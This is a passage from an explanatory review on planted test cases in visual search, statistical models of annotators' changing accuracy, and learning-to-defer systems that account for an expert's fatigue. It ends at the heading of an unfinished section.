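The added targets also have to resemble the real ones. In another of the 2007 experiments, frequently showing one kind of tool helped people find a rarer tool, but showing a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

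### Four experiments with scattered targets

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help when they are scattered through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among similar-looking Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays, without feedback. In one condition the researchers added a block of 50 displays, half of them with a T, and in another they scattered 50 extra displays containing a T through the session. The students received feedback on all the added displays. Both methods helped them find more of the ordinary targets, to a similar degree.

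In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more its detection improved, with no improvement for a letter that never appeared among them.

The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why. Planted targets raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%. People did not inspect more items before giving up, but they tended to look first at items resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 18% to 12.5%. This change in where people looked explains why the benefit did not extend to different targets.

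In the fourth experiment, half of the 81 participants got feedback on the planted targets. Detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9% overall, and the improvement did not differ reliably between participants with and without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted cases work mainly by making targets seem more common, not through feedback.

The feedback group had a higher hit rate overall (75% against 68%), but its advantage was not reliably greater in the blocks with planted cases than in the control blocks, where nobody got feedback. The groups may therefore have differed regardless of feedback. Still, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from feedback, and only the feedback group improved on the rarely planted letter.

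The experiments are encouraging, but their conditions were much more favourable than those in an airport or a clinic. Planted cases made up between a sixth and a quarter of the displays, compared with about 3% at the airport. The targets were simple letters, and false alarms were so rare that a looser criterion could have gone unnoticed. The experiments also did not test whether planted cases slow a decline over time.

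### Why feedback on planted targets can help

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, because nearly every message confirms a "no". Feedback on planted targets can still help, because it comes after cases where the correct answer is "yes".

If people get feedback only on planted positives, every message tells them that a target was present. The feedback never confirms a correct "no" or reveals a false alarm. It also shows people which targets they missed. In the fourth experiment, people without feedback missed about 30% of the planted targets, and the ones they missed could not make targets seem more common to them.

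*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed a target in 20% of the displays they had correctly judged to be empty. The false messages raised both hits and false alarms, as the invented criticism did in Kunar's experiments. Honest feedback that covers only planted positives could also raise false alarms, because it gives people no reason to become stricter about reporting targets. At airports, the message that a suspicious bag contains no projection may partly counteract this.

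Mackworth's loudspeaker messages, which prevented a decline over two hours, also gave feedback only after real signals. His result may not apply to people who search images at their own pace. At airports, hit rates fell in busy sessions even though screeners were using TIP and getting its feedback. They might have fallen further without TIP, but an airport that doesn't plant images has no hit rate to compare.

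### Planted cases instead of a second reader

Australian breast screening uses double reading, and a third radiologist settles disagreements. Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on planted cases. Their participants, mostly students, searched simulated images, 4% of which contained a target. Under double reading, two people searched each image. Under the alternative, one person searched each image, and the time saved was spent searching for planted targets, which raised prevalence to 44%. Participants knew about the planted targets and received feedback on them. Reviewers then checked the disputed or suspicious images.

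In Chen and Howe's first experiment, which used letters as targets, planting test cases made people readier to report a target, but the evidence for higher d′ was weak. The second experiment used blurred ovals that looked more like tumours. Hits rose, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth testing in a clinic.

These results are compatible with those of Becker's team. Chen and Howe compared planted cases with double reading, not with a single reader who saw no planted cases, so planting may have helped, but no more than double reading did. The ovals were also harder to distinguish from the background than Becker's letters, so a looser criterion produced many more false alarms. Mammograms are hard to judge too, which makes the second experiment the better guide to screening. But it involved only 14 initial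 observers and cannot show how trained radiologists would respond.

### The cost of planting enough cases

A few planted cases take little time to read but barely change prevalence. Suppose 1,000 mammograms include six cancers, and each mammogram takes a minute to read.

| Prevalence after planting | Planted cancers | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4 minutes |
| 5% | 46 | 46 minutes |
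| 10% | 104 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 50% | 988 | 16 hours 28 minutes |

Radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study still missed many of the planted cancers at a prevalence of 1%. Raising prevalence to 10% would add about a tenth to the workload, which could tire radiologists. A hospital would also have to intercept reports on planted cases, and any rise in false alarms would lead to more unnecessary tests for real patients.

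Planting can also create a new kind of mistake. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected image. They recommend continuing covert tests, partly because these remind screeners that a threat can be real.

In a triage system, the planted cases should resemble those the model refers to the expert. If the model decides the easy cases, an expert's hit rate on obvious planted tumours is a poor estimate of their accuracy on the rest. Planting cases also changes the queue, so the hit rate may fall if the service later removes them.

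More realistic images would solve some of these problems. Some airports, mainly when screening checked luggage, use stored images of whole bags with a prohibited item already inside. Staff can remove unrealistic images in advance, and adding images of harmless bags lets them measure false alarms. Image generators could supply enough new cases that readers would not see the same ones repeatedly. But a hospital would first have to check that radiologists cannot tell synthetic tumours from real ones, and that they find both equally often when the tumours are equally subtle.

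## How can an annotator's changing reliability be estimated?

Planted cases are usually too few to follow one annotator's accuracy closely. When several people label the same case, their disagreements also help show how reliable each of them is.

### Error rates without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when the true answers are unknown. Their example was patient records. For every annotator, the model has a table with the probability of each answer given each true label. With only two labels, the table amounts to a hit rate and a false alarm rate. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a crowdsourcing program, describes two steps, which the computer repeats until the estimates settle:

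1. Estimate the probability of each possible true label for every case, using the annotators' answers, their error rates and how common each label is.
2. Re-estimate the annotators' error rates, using those probabilities in place of the true labels.

How often three annotators agree with each other can reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose there are two labels, each annotator is equally accurate on both, and annotators A, B and C make mistakes independently. A and B agree on 82% of cases, and C agrees with each of them on 74%. If all three do better than chance, A and B must be right 90% of the time and C 80%. Two annotators would not be enough, because 82% agreement could also mean that one is always right and the other is right 82% of the time.

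The model assumes that each person's error rates stay constant. Suppose an annotator is right 95% of the time in the first half of a session and 75% in the second, so the model estimates their accuracy at about 85% for the whole session. Late in the session, this annotator disagrees with a colleague whose accuracy stays at 80%. If the two labels are equally common, the model gives the first annotator a 59% chance of being right. The true chance is 43%, so the model chooses the less likely label.

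Constant error rates can still be a useful approximation. In *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012) tested a Bayesian relative of the model on 963 images that volunteers had searched for supernovas (exploding stars). Given the true labels for four-fifths of the images, it ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for a simple majority vote.

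Other data suggest that reliability changes. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) reports that workers' accuracy on some sets of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Short sets can produce large differences by chance, but accuracy on neighbouring sets was also correlated (above 0.3) in two workers with over 50,000 annotations each, so chance is not the whole explanation. Runs of easy or hard tasks could be part of the explanation.

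### Counting with forgetting

The simplest way to track an annotator's changing reliability is to count right and wrong answers, but shrink the old counts whenever a new answer arrives. Suppose an annotator starts with 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, then gives a wrong answer, a right one and another wrong one. In the last two columns of the table, the system multiplies both old counts by 0.8 before adding each new answer.

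| Latest answer | Plain count (right, wrong) | Estimate | Shrinking count (right, wrong) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18, 2 | 90% | 18, 2 | 90% |
| Wrong | 18, 3 | 86% | 14.4, 2.6 | 85% |
| Right | 19, 3 | 86% | 12.5, 2.1 | 86% |
| Wrong | 19, 4 | 83% | 10.0, 2.7 | 79% |

The shrinking count reacts more strongly, but it can react to chance as well as to a real change. Someone whose accuracy stays at 90% will produce the sequence wrong, right, wrong about twice in 200 cases by chance. With a factor of 0.8, the two counts eventually add up to only about five, so a single mistake lowers an estimate from 90% to 72%.

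A factor closer to 1 makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect changes in accuracy. The best factor depends on how fast accuracy changes. Suppose accuracy has been 90% for a long time and then falls steadily to 80%, and the system learns after every case whether the answer was right. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate at the end of the fall, in percentage points.

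| Factor | Long-run total of the counts | Error if the fall takes 200 cases | Error if it takes 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5.1 | 9.3 |

Of these factors, 0.98 is best for the slow fall and 0.95 for the fast one. But on the fast fall, even 0.95 leaves an error of 8.4 points, hardly better than the 10 points from ignoring the decline. The last column also applies to slow declines when few cases have known answers. If only one in ten does, a fall over 200 cases provides just 20 observations.

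This method also treats a night's sleep like the gap between any two cases, unless the designer makes the counts shrink more after a rest.

### Tracking accuracy as a hidden state

A state-space model treats accuracy as a hidden quantity that changes between cases. Its transition model describes how accuracy can change, and its observation model gives the probability of each answer at a given accuracy. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, applied this idea to annotators. According to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), the change in their transition model is random, with an average of zero and the same variance for everyone:

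p_t = p_{t−1} + ε_t, where ε_t ~ N(0, σ²)

In the simplest observation model, an annotator with accuracy p_t answers correctly with probability p_t and incorrectly with probability 1 − p_t.

Donmez's team estimated an annotator's accuracy with a particle filter, which represents it by many weighted guesses. At each step, the filter moves every guess by a random amount and then gives more weight to guesses that fit the new answer. Suppose there are three equally weighted guesses, 95%, 85% and 75%. After a wrong answer, the weights become 11%, 33% and 56%, and the weighted average falls from 85% to 81%. If nobody knows the right answer, but the other annotators' labels make it 70% likely that this answer is wrong, the average falls only to 84%.

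The variance σ² plays the same role as the forgetting factor. A large variance makes the filter follow recent answers closely, while a small one makes the estimate steady but slow to change. With the same variance for everyone, the filter will react too strongly to a steady annotator or too weakly to an erratic one.

Donmez and colleagues also used the filter to choose which annotators to ask next. They report that this gave significantly better labels than taking a majority vote of all the annotators, and that the filter tracked true accuracy quite well without known answers. But all the evidence came from simulations, as Jung, Park and Lease (2014) point out in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, so it does not show that real people's accuracy changes in the way the model assumes.

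Simpson and colleagues combined a random walk with a full table of error rates for each person, so hits and false alarms could change separately. They examined four supernova volunteers who had each classified more than 20,000 candidates. Two drifted gradually. The other two changed suddenly, and one of them later returned to the earlier pattern. The researchers think the sustained changes are probably real, but warn that smaller fluctuations may only reflect a few very easy images.

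Their method first goes forward through the answers and then backward, so that later answers can correct earlier estimates. The backward pass helps clean a finished data set. A system that must decide now whether to send a case to an expert can use only the forward pass, so its estimates will be less certain than the smoothed estimates in a retrospective analysis.

### Predicting the next answer

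In a random walk, accuracy has no normal level to which it returns. Jung and colleagues used a more general model:

x_t = c + φ·x_{t−1} + ε_t

The probability that the next answer is right is 1 / (1 + e^(−x_t)). A random walk is the special case with c = 0 and φ = 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, right and wrong answers tend to come in streaks, and x drifts back towards c / (1 − φ). If φ is negative, right and wrong answers tend to alternate. Two workers who were each right on five of ten cases can therefore have very different chances of being right on the eleventh, for example if one alternated between right and wrong answers and the other made all the mistakes near the start.

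The same equation can describe recovery after a bad spell. With c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, the long-run value of x is 1, which means 73% accuracy. A worker who starts at x = −1 is right 27% of the time, and their predicted accuracy rises to 31% on the next case and 35% on the one after.

Jung's team tested the model on crowd workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. The paper reports 63 workers in one place and 73 in another. Workers made 163 judgements on average. The model learned from each worker's first ten answers and then predicted, one case at a time, whether the next answer would be right. Its only input was the record of right and wrong answers, so it did not account for the time, breaks or the difficulty of the next case.

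The model predicted better than the worker's running accuracy in most cases. When the researchers let it skip uncertain predictions, its accuracy rose from 65% to as much as 82%, while predictions from running accuracy did not improve. The team also used the predictions to produce relevance labels, which were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% using running accuracy and 59% for the workers' original labels. The 79% comes from a version that skipped uncertain predictions, which may account for part of its advantage.

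The model requires data on whether past answers were right. Jung and Lease's *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision* later compared two ways of using a small number of known answers, either only for initial training or for periodic updates. Initial training alone cannot reveal a decline that begins afterwards.

### Attentive and inattentive states

If people alternate between paying attention and not, a model of gradual drift fits poorly. A hidden Markov model instead has a few separate states and probabilities of moving between them. Suppose an attentive annotator is right 95% of the time and an inattentive one 50%. After each case, an attentive annotator has a 2% chance of becoming inattentive, and an inattentive one a 20% chance of recovering.

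In the long run, this annotator is inattentive 9% of the time and right 91% of the time. After one mistake, the probability of inattention on that case rises to 50%, and the expected accuracy on the next case falls to 77%. A second mistake in a row lowers it to 63%, while a correct answer raises it to 85%. The estimates change quickly because the model assumes that an attentive person rarely errs. If a few hard cases arrive together, mistakes on them can raise the estimated probability of inattention even when the annotator is attentive.

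In *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, Yin and Chen compared seven models of how work quality changes, including Markov and autoregressive models. They included the effect of payments, since a bonus can change how carefully people work even if they are just as tired.

### When the estimate changes but the annotator has not

Triage can change people's measured accuracy just by changing the mix of cases they see. If an improved model starts to settle more of the easy cases itself, any method that uses only right and wrong answers will show a decline, even though the annotator has not changed. Presenting cases in random order prevents a trend in difficulty within a batch, and estimating reliability separately for easy and hard cases helps when the mix changes.

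Shared mistakes are harder to detect. Dawid and Skene assume that annotators err independently given the true label. If two of three moderators tire and start passing doubtful posts, they will agree with each other and disagree with the third, who may then appear the unreliable one. If all three change in the same way, their agreement may not fall at all, and only outside evidence, such as planted cases, can reveal the decline.

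### Annotation over days and weeks

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) examined crowd workers who had completed more than 100 tasks describing images, answering questions or verifying other people's work. Their accuracy changed very little between their first and last tasks, although their wording became slightly more repetitive. For verification, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority, which would hide a decline that all workers shared. The comparison also spanned any rests workers took between tasks, so it is weak evidence about accuracy during a single long session.

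An average can also hide individual declines. Mou and colleagues found 18 image annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a 200-image session.

In a smaller study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their kappa, a measure of agreement adjusted for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Tweet length and the certainty that a tweet was in Setswana made almost no difference to agreement. The students worked faster in later batches, but agreement was no lower on tweets they labelled quickly.

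The researchers suspected that two of the students had started to label on autopilot, because their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. However, labels in random order, in the proportions of the finished data set, would give an average run of about 1.6, so the increase is small enough that a change in the mix of tweets could explain it.

Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have a similar context and level of energy. But the gaps between labels were longest in the later batches, when exams and deadlines were approaching, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from other changes. The near-perfect agreement within a minute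 might also mean that the students sometimes worked together, although the software did not show them each other's labels.

Showing people the same case twice checks each annotator more directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked phrasing they found annoying in research papers, and 80 items came up again without warning. One annotator gave the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The second annotator found 5.6% of items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. This annotator's rate was flat within each batch, so a model that allows jumps between sessions would fit better than one with gradual drift. Repeats only measure consistency, so they miss errors that an annotator makes both times.

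Practice can offset tiredness. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled persuasion techniques in 30 dialogues each, spent two weeks on about 174 others, and then labelled the first 30 again.

| Measure | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per dialogue | 6.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Agreement among experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.383 | 0.405 |
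| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Self-reported workload score | 50.8 | 60.6 |

Annotators felt more competent the second time, but also reported more effort and frustration. A language model given 30 of the later labels as examples did slightly better than one given the earlier labels. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, but they had no known answers to check accuracy against. Even with known answers, accuracy could look flat because gains from practice offset losses from fatigue. A model fitted only to such data would not predict how accuracy changes once practice stops helping but fatigue continues.

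### Short breaks in crowd work

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested whether short diversions keep workers engaged. They recruited 30 people for each combination of three tasks and three conditions, and prepared at least an hour of work. Some workers occasionally got a comic to read, some could gamble part of their earnings in a game with no expected gain, and the rest had no breaks. The table shows how much work people with each type of break did compared with those without breaks, as implied by the study's regression coefficients. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

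| Task | With comics | With the game |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times as much* | 3.0 times as much* |
| Matching database entries | 2.8 times as much* | 1.3 times as much |
| Identifying the subject of images | 1.5 times as much | 0.5 times as much* |

The researchers suggest that the game was a distraction from the quick, easy image task. Accuracy on questions with known answers improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly. Breaks also changed who was still working late in the batch. If breaks keep bored people working, average accuracy could stay the same or fall even though each person works more accurately than they would have without a break. To separate the effect on each person's accuracy from the effect on who stays, a study would have to follow the same people over time and account for when each of them stops.

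## How should a system defer when the expert's accuracy changes with time?

Some changes in an expert's accuracy do not depend on what the system does. A radiologist may read less accurately at 4 a.m. than at 10 a.m., even if the system has sent few cases. This kind of drift is the easiest to handle because deferring a case does not affect it.

### The optimal rule at each moment

The standard rule defers when the expert's chance of being right on a case is at least the model's highest class probability. Mou and colleagues add the time t to the expert's side:

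defer at time t if P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x)

Here m_t is the answer the expert would give at time t. The model's side has no time index because the researchers assume the task stays the same, so a given scan is equally likely to show a tumour at any hour. In the simplest version, t is a case's position in the session, but it could also be a set of measurements of the expert's state.

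The rule considers one case at a time, but it still minimises the expected number of errors over the whole day. That number is the sum of the error probabilities for each case, and each probability depends only on who decides that case. Deferring at 10 a.m. changes neither the expert's accuracy at 4 p.m. nor the cases that arrive then, so accepting a worse decision now would not improve later ones. This would no longer be true if each referral tired the expert or if the service limited the number of referrals, because a referral now could then make a later one less accurate or impossible.

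Comparing case by case also fails when a decision affects the patient's later condition. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) studies treatments that continue over many steps. A model's choice may seem acceptable today but lead to harm that a clinician cannot reverse later. The paper's method, sequential learning to defer, compares deferring now with deferring one step later. It estimates the patient's long-term outcome in both cases, allowing for further deferrals, and subtracts a fixed penalty for the clinician's time. The clinician decides if deferring now is likely enough to be better. The method models changes over time in patients and their responses to treatment, but not clinician fatigue.

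### Training a rule that depends on time

Mou and colleagues call their method Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer. As in Mozannar and Sontag's method, the network has one output for each label and an extra one for "defer". It converts these outputs into shares, q, that add up to 1. For a training case with true label y, which the expert labelled m_t at time t, the loss is

loss = −log q_y − 1{m_t = y} · log q_defer

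The loss is lower when the network gives a larger share to the true label. If the expert was right, it is also lower when the network gives a larger share to deferral. The labels and deferral compete because the shares have a fixed total. Writing a_t for the expert's chance of being right on the case at time t, the average loss is lowest when

q_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + a_t)

q_defer = a_t / (1 + a_t)

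Both shares have the same denominator, so deferral gets the largest share when a_t is higher than the model's top probability, as the optimal rule requires. In the earlier example, the model is at 85%, and the expert is at 90% in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. In the morning, the top label gets a share of 0.45 and deferral gets 0.47, so the system defers. In the afternoon, the top label gets 0.47 and deferral gets 0.44, so the model decides.

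The researchers made the "defer" output depend on time in two ways. In the per-step version, the network has a separate deferral output, or head, for each position in the session. A network built for sessions of 50 images has 50 heads, and in a longer session it has to reuse the last head from the 51st image onward.

The other version uses a recurrent neural network, which processes cases in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. At each step, it receives the current case and a signal showing whether the expert's last known answer was right. This signal is always up to date in training, because the training data contain the expert's answer to every case. In use, the signal is updated only when the system defers a case and someone later checks the expert's answer. Until then, the network keeps receiving the last known result.

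### Three annotators whose accuracy changed

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. In an earlier project, 2,571 crowd workers had each labelled 200 of its test images in sequence and answered ten attention checks. Of the 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten points during the session, nine had passed the checks. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the declines.

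Mou's team chose three annotators with clear and different patterns.

| Annotator | Attention checks passed | Accuracy over the session |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 6 of 10 | Nearly perfect for about 120 images, then a sharp fall |
| 1004 | 9 of 10 | A drop to about 15% around images 100 to 120, then a recovery |
| 54 | 8 of 10 | Nearly perfect for most of the session, then a decline and partial recovery |

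Annotator 454 failed the checks, which required a score of 75%, so a company might have rejected this person's work.

The annotators had not labelled the training images, so the researchers simulated their answers. They smoothed each person's record into a curve of 50 steps. At each step, the simulated expert answered correctly with the curve's probability for that step, whatever the image. The researchers then tested the trained systems on new images with the simulated expert, and again with each annotator's 200 real answers. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system.

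| Expert's answers | Deferral rule | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Simulated | One head per step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Simulated | Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Real | Ignores time | 87.7% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Real | One head per step | 92.2% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| Real | Recurrent network | 91.5% | 90.8% | 96.1% |

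In simulation, accounting for time improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. With annotators' real answers, the recurrent network improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point gain, for annotator 54, could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 1.9. Coverage, the share of cases the model decides itself, rose when the annotator's accuracy dropped, while the rule that ignored time deferred in the same way throughout.

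The test with real answers is weaker than it looks because the researchers calculated each accuracy curve from the same 200 answers they used in the test, so the system already had information about when the annotator would do badly in that session. The test shows that the method still works when some images are harder for the annotator than others, which the simulation left out, but not that a curve from one session would fit the next. Annotator 1004, for example, might never have another lapse around the 110th image.

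The annotators had also labelled every image. In the simulation, the expert's accuracy follows the same curve even while the model is deciding, but a person who sees only some of the images may tire more slowly.

### X-rays and tweets

To test deferral on medical images, Mou's team used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They simulated a radiologist whose accuracy rose and fell over a working week, following the pattern of edits to residents' draft reports in the Basel study by Vosshenrich and colleagues. Mou's team amplified these changes because the original ones were too small to affect whether the radiologist or the algorithm should decide. They describe the result as a stress test, so it does not estimate how much a hospital would gain.

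They trained a separate version of every system, including the time-blind ones, for each weekday, so the comparison measures only adaptation within a day. They calculated AUC from the radiologist's yes-or-no answer on deferred cases and the model's probability on the rest.

| Source of the weekly pattern | Ignores time | One head per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
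| Emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |

The gains were largest for findings that the model recognised poorly. For fractures, AUC rose from 0.736 to 0.809 when the system had one head per step and used the pattern from all residents. When a single system covered the whole week, the per-step version gained about as much as before and the recurrent network somewhat less.

The last experiment used 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. The researchers invented three experts whose accuracy changed over sequences of ten tweets. One declined steadily from 100% to 55%, one improved briefly and then tired, and one improved with practice from 65% to about 94%. The recurrent network beat the time-blind rule by 1.4, 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points respectively, so the method can also make use of an expert's improvement. However, the researchers chose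 all three accuracy curves to cross the model's own accuracy of about 88%, so switching between the expert and the model could help in every case.

### How much does feedback help?

The recurrent network uses the expert's usual pattern over a session, learned in training, and feedback on the expert's recent answers. When Mou and colleagues removed the feedback in the simulated image experiment, accuracy fell by 0.36 percentage points for annotator 454 and by less than 0.05 for the others. The expert's accuracy followed the same curve in training and testing, so an image's position in the session already provided most of the information the feedback could add.

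Feedback should matter more when the expert departs from the usual pattern. To test this, the team lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by 15 percentage points for five steps, at ten different places in the session.

| Percentage points of system accuracy | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the time-blind rule, usual pattern | 3.33 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| Gain over the time-blind rule, during the drop | 2.43 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
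| Contribution of feedback, usual pattern | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Contribution of feedback, during the drop | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Feedback helped more during the drop, but it offset only part of the loss. Without feedback, the network would have done slightly worse than the time-blind rule for annotator 54.

Late feedback was less useful than unreliable feedback. For annotator 454, the contribution fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points when results arrived only every ten steps, but only to 0.27 when 30% of the results were wrong. Old results reflect the expert's earlier accuracy, while occasional errors tend to average out. In breast screening, it can take years to discover a missed cancer, so this feedback could not show that a reader is currently tired.

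The researchers also extended the sessions from 50 steps to 60. When annotator 54's accuracy in the extra steps was ten points lower than at step 50, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the time-blind rule, even though it received feedback. The per-step version reused its last head for the extra steps and beat the time-blind rule in every variation. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a system can exploit a familiar pattern, but much weaker evidence that it can follow an unfamiliar one.

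### What if the system stops asking the expert?

A system can normally measure the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time and the system estimates the expert's accuracy at 80%, so the model decides every case. If the expert recovers to 90% after lunch, the system gets no new answers from the expert to correct its estimate, and its accuracy stays at 85% when deferring would raise it to 90%. Overestimating the expert is easier to correct, because the system keeps deferring and so keeps recording the expert's errors.

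The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that currently looks worse in order to learn about it. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, use it in a system that learns while it works, with experts who come and go and whose accuracy can change. For each case:

1. The system scores every possible label and every available expert, and normally chooses the highest score.
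2. With a small probability γ_t, it instead chooses at random among all the labels and available experts.
3. It finds out whether the chosen answer was right, but not how the other options would have done.
4. It updates the scores, giving more weight to results from unlikely choices. A result from an expert whom the system had only a 2% chance of choosing counts fifty times, to make up for the cases on which it did not ask that expert.

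In the theoretical analysis, the system chooses at random on the t-th case with probability γ_t = t^(−1/3), capped at one half. This probability is 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth.

Dang and colleagues proved a limit on the system's regret, which is its extra loss from errors and consultations compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Over T cases, the expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average regret per case shrinks towards zero. A fixed strategy can respond to time if time is one of its inputs, but this analysis covers only linear strategies, which limits how they can respond. If the hour is the only time input, a linear strategy can defer a given kind of case only during one unbroken part of the day. It cannot defer in the morning, stop before lunch and start again afterwards unless the designer adds another input, such as the time since the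 last break. The proof also assumes, in effect, that a single linear strategy is the best one on every case.

In one experiment, a system classified 100,000 news articles with the help of three simulated experts, whose knowledge gradually moved from some topics to others. It mostly sent articles to experts who got them right, even as their expertise changed. But the change was spread over all 100,000 articles, so it was much slower than the decline in a radiologist's accuracy from fatigue during a shift.

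### The limits of exploration

Exploration that shrinks over time is poorly suited to an expert who tires and recovers every day. Suppose a service has one expert, two possible labels and 80 cases a day. After 100 days, the exploration rate γ_t is 5%. If the scores never favour the expert, the system consults the expert only through random choices, about 1.3 times a day. A constant rate would avoid this decline, but the losses from exploring would continue indefinitely.

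Random choice is also dangerous in medicine. If a system picked at random from two labels and one expert, a third of its random choices would give the patient the wrong label. A hospital would have to explore only by asking the expert more often.

Even then, the system would learn slowly. If an expert's accuracy was known to be 80%, the system needs about 107 new answers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 90% at the 5% significance level. If it refers one case in 20 to test the expert, collecting those answers takes more than 2,000 cases. Exploration could show that an expert has improved since last month, but usually not that the expert has recovered in the past few hours. Planted cases provide answers without depending on the deferral rule, but they add to the expert's work.

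### Asking when the answer is uncertain

A system can ask the experts whose accuracy is most uncertain, rather than exploring at random. Suppose it estimates an expert's accuracy at 80%, but the data are also compatible with 88%. If the model is right 85% of the time, the expert could still be better, so the system asks. As answers accumulate, the plausible range narrows, and the system stops asking if the expert is clearly worse than the model.

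*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence bonus of this kind for numerical forecasts. Its system also learns to correct experts' predictable errors. A forecaster who is always too high by the same amount can be very useful after correction, but their early results look bad because the system has not yet learned the correction. The bonus makes the system less likely to give up on such a forecaster too soon. To follow a person whose accuracy changes, the plausible range would also have to widen again while the system is not asking that person, as it does in the random-walk models of annotators.

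### Learning about experts without asking them

A system can sometimes learn about one expert from another's forecasts. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, first train their system on past records that contain every expert's forecast, so that it learns how the forecasts and the true outcome vary together. In use, the system sees only the forecast of the expert it consults, but it updates its estimates for the others too. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 given what the system already knows, seeing one reduces the variance of its estimate of the other by 36%.

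This system always takes the option with the lowest predicted cost and never explores deliberately. On one data set, its cost was 2.50, compared with 2.77 and 3.07 for two exploring rules that used the same forecasting model. However, the experts were statistical models, and the system learned the true outcome every time, whichever expert it had consulted. Two radiologists on the same night shift may tire together, so errors by one could suggest that the other is also becoming less accurate. But if only one of them had slept badly, the system could not detect it from the other's answers.

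A system can also assume that an expert recovers with time. In the autoregressive model that Jung and colleagues used for crowd workers, estimated accuracy can drift back towards its normal level without any new answers. Suppose the normal level is 90%, the current estimate is 80% and φ, which controls the speed of the return, is 0.99. The model works with the log-odds of a right answer, which rise from 1.39 (80%) towards 2.20 (90%) and pass 1.73 (85%) after 56 cases. A system whose own model is right 85% of the time then starts deferring again, and can use the expert's new answers to check whether the expert has recovered.

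## How should a system defer when each referral tires the expert?

In the experiments by Mou and colleagues, the expert's accuracy follows the same course whatever the system does. If accuracy instead falls with each case the expert handles, referring a case now makes the expert less accurate on every case referred later. A system that considers one case at a time ignores this effect and can refer too many. The method of Joshi and colleagues accounts for later consequences, but only for the same patient, whereas fatigue from one patient's referral affects how accurately the expert reads other patients' cases.

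### A four-case example

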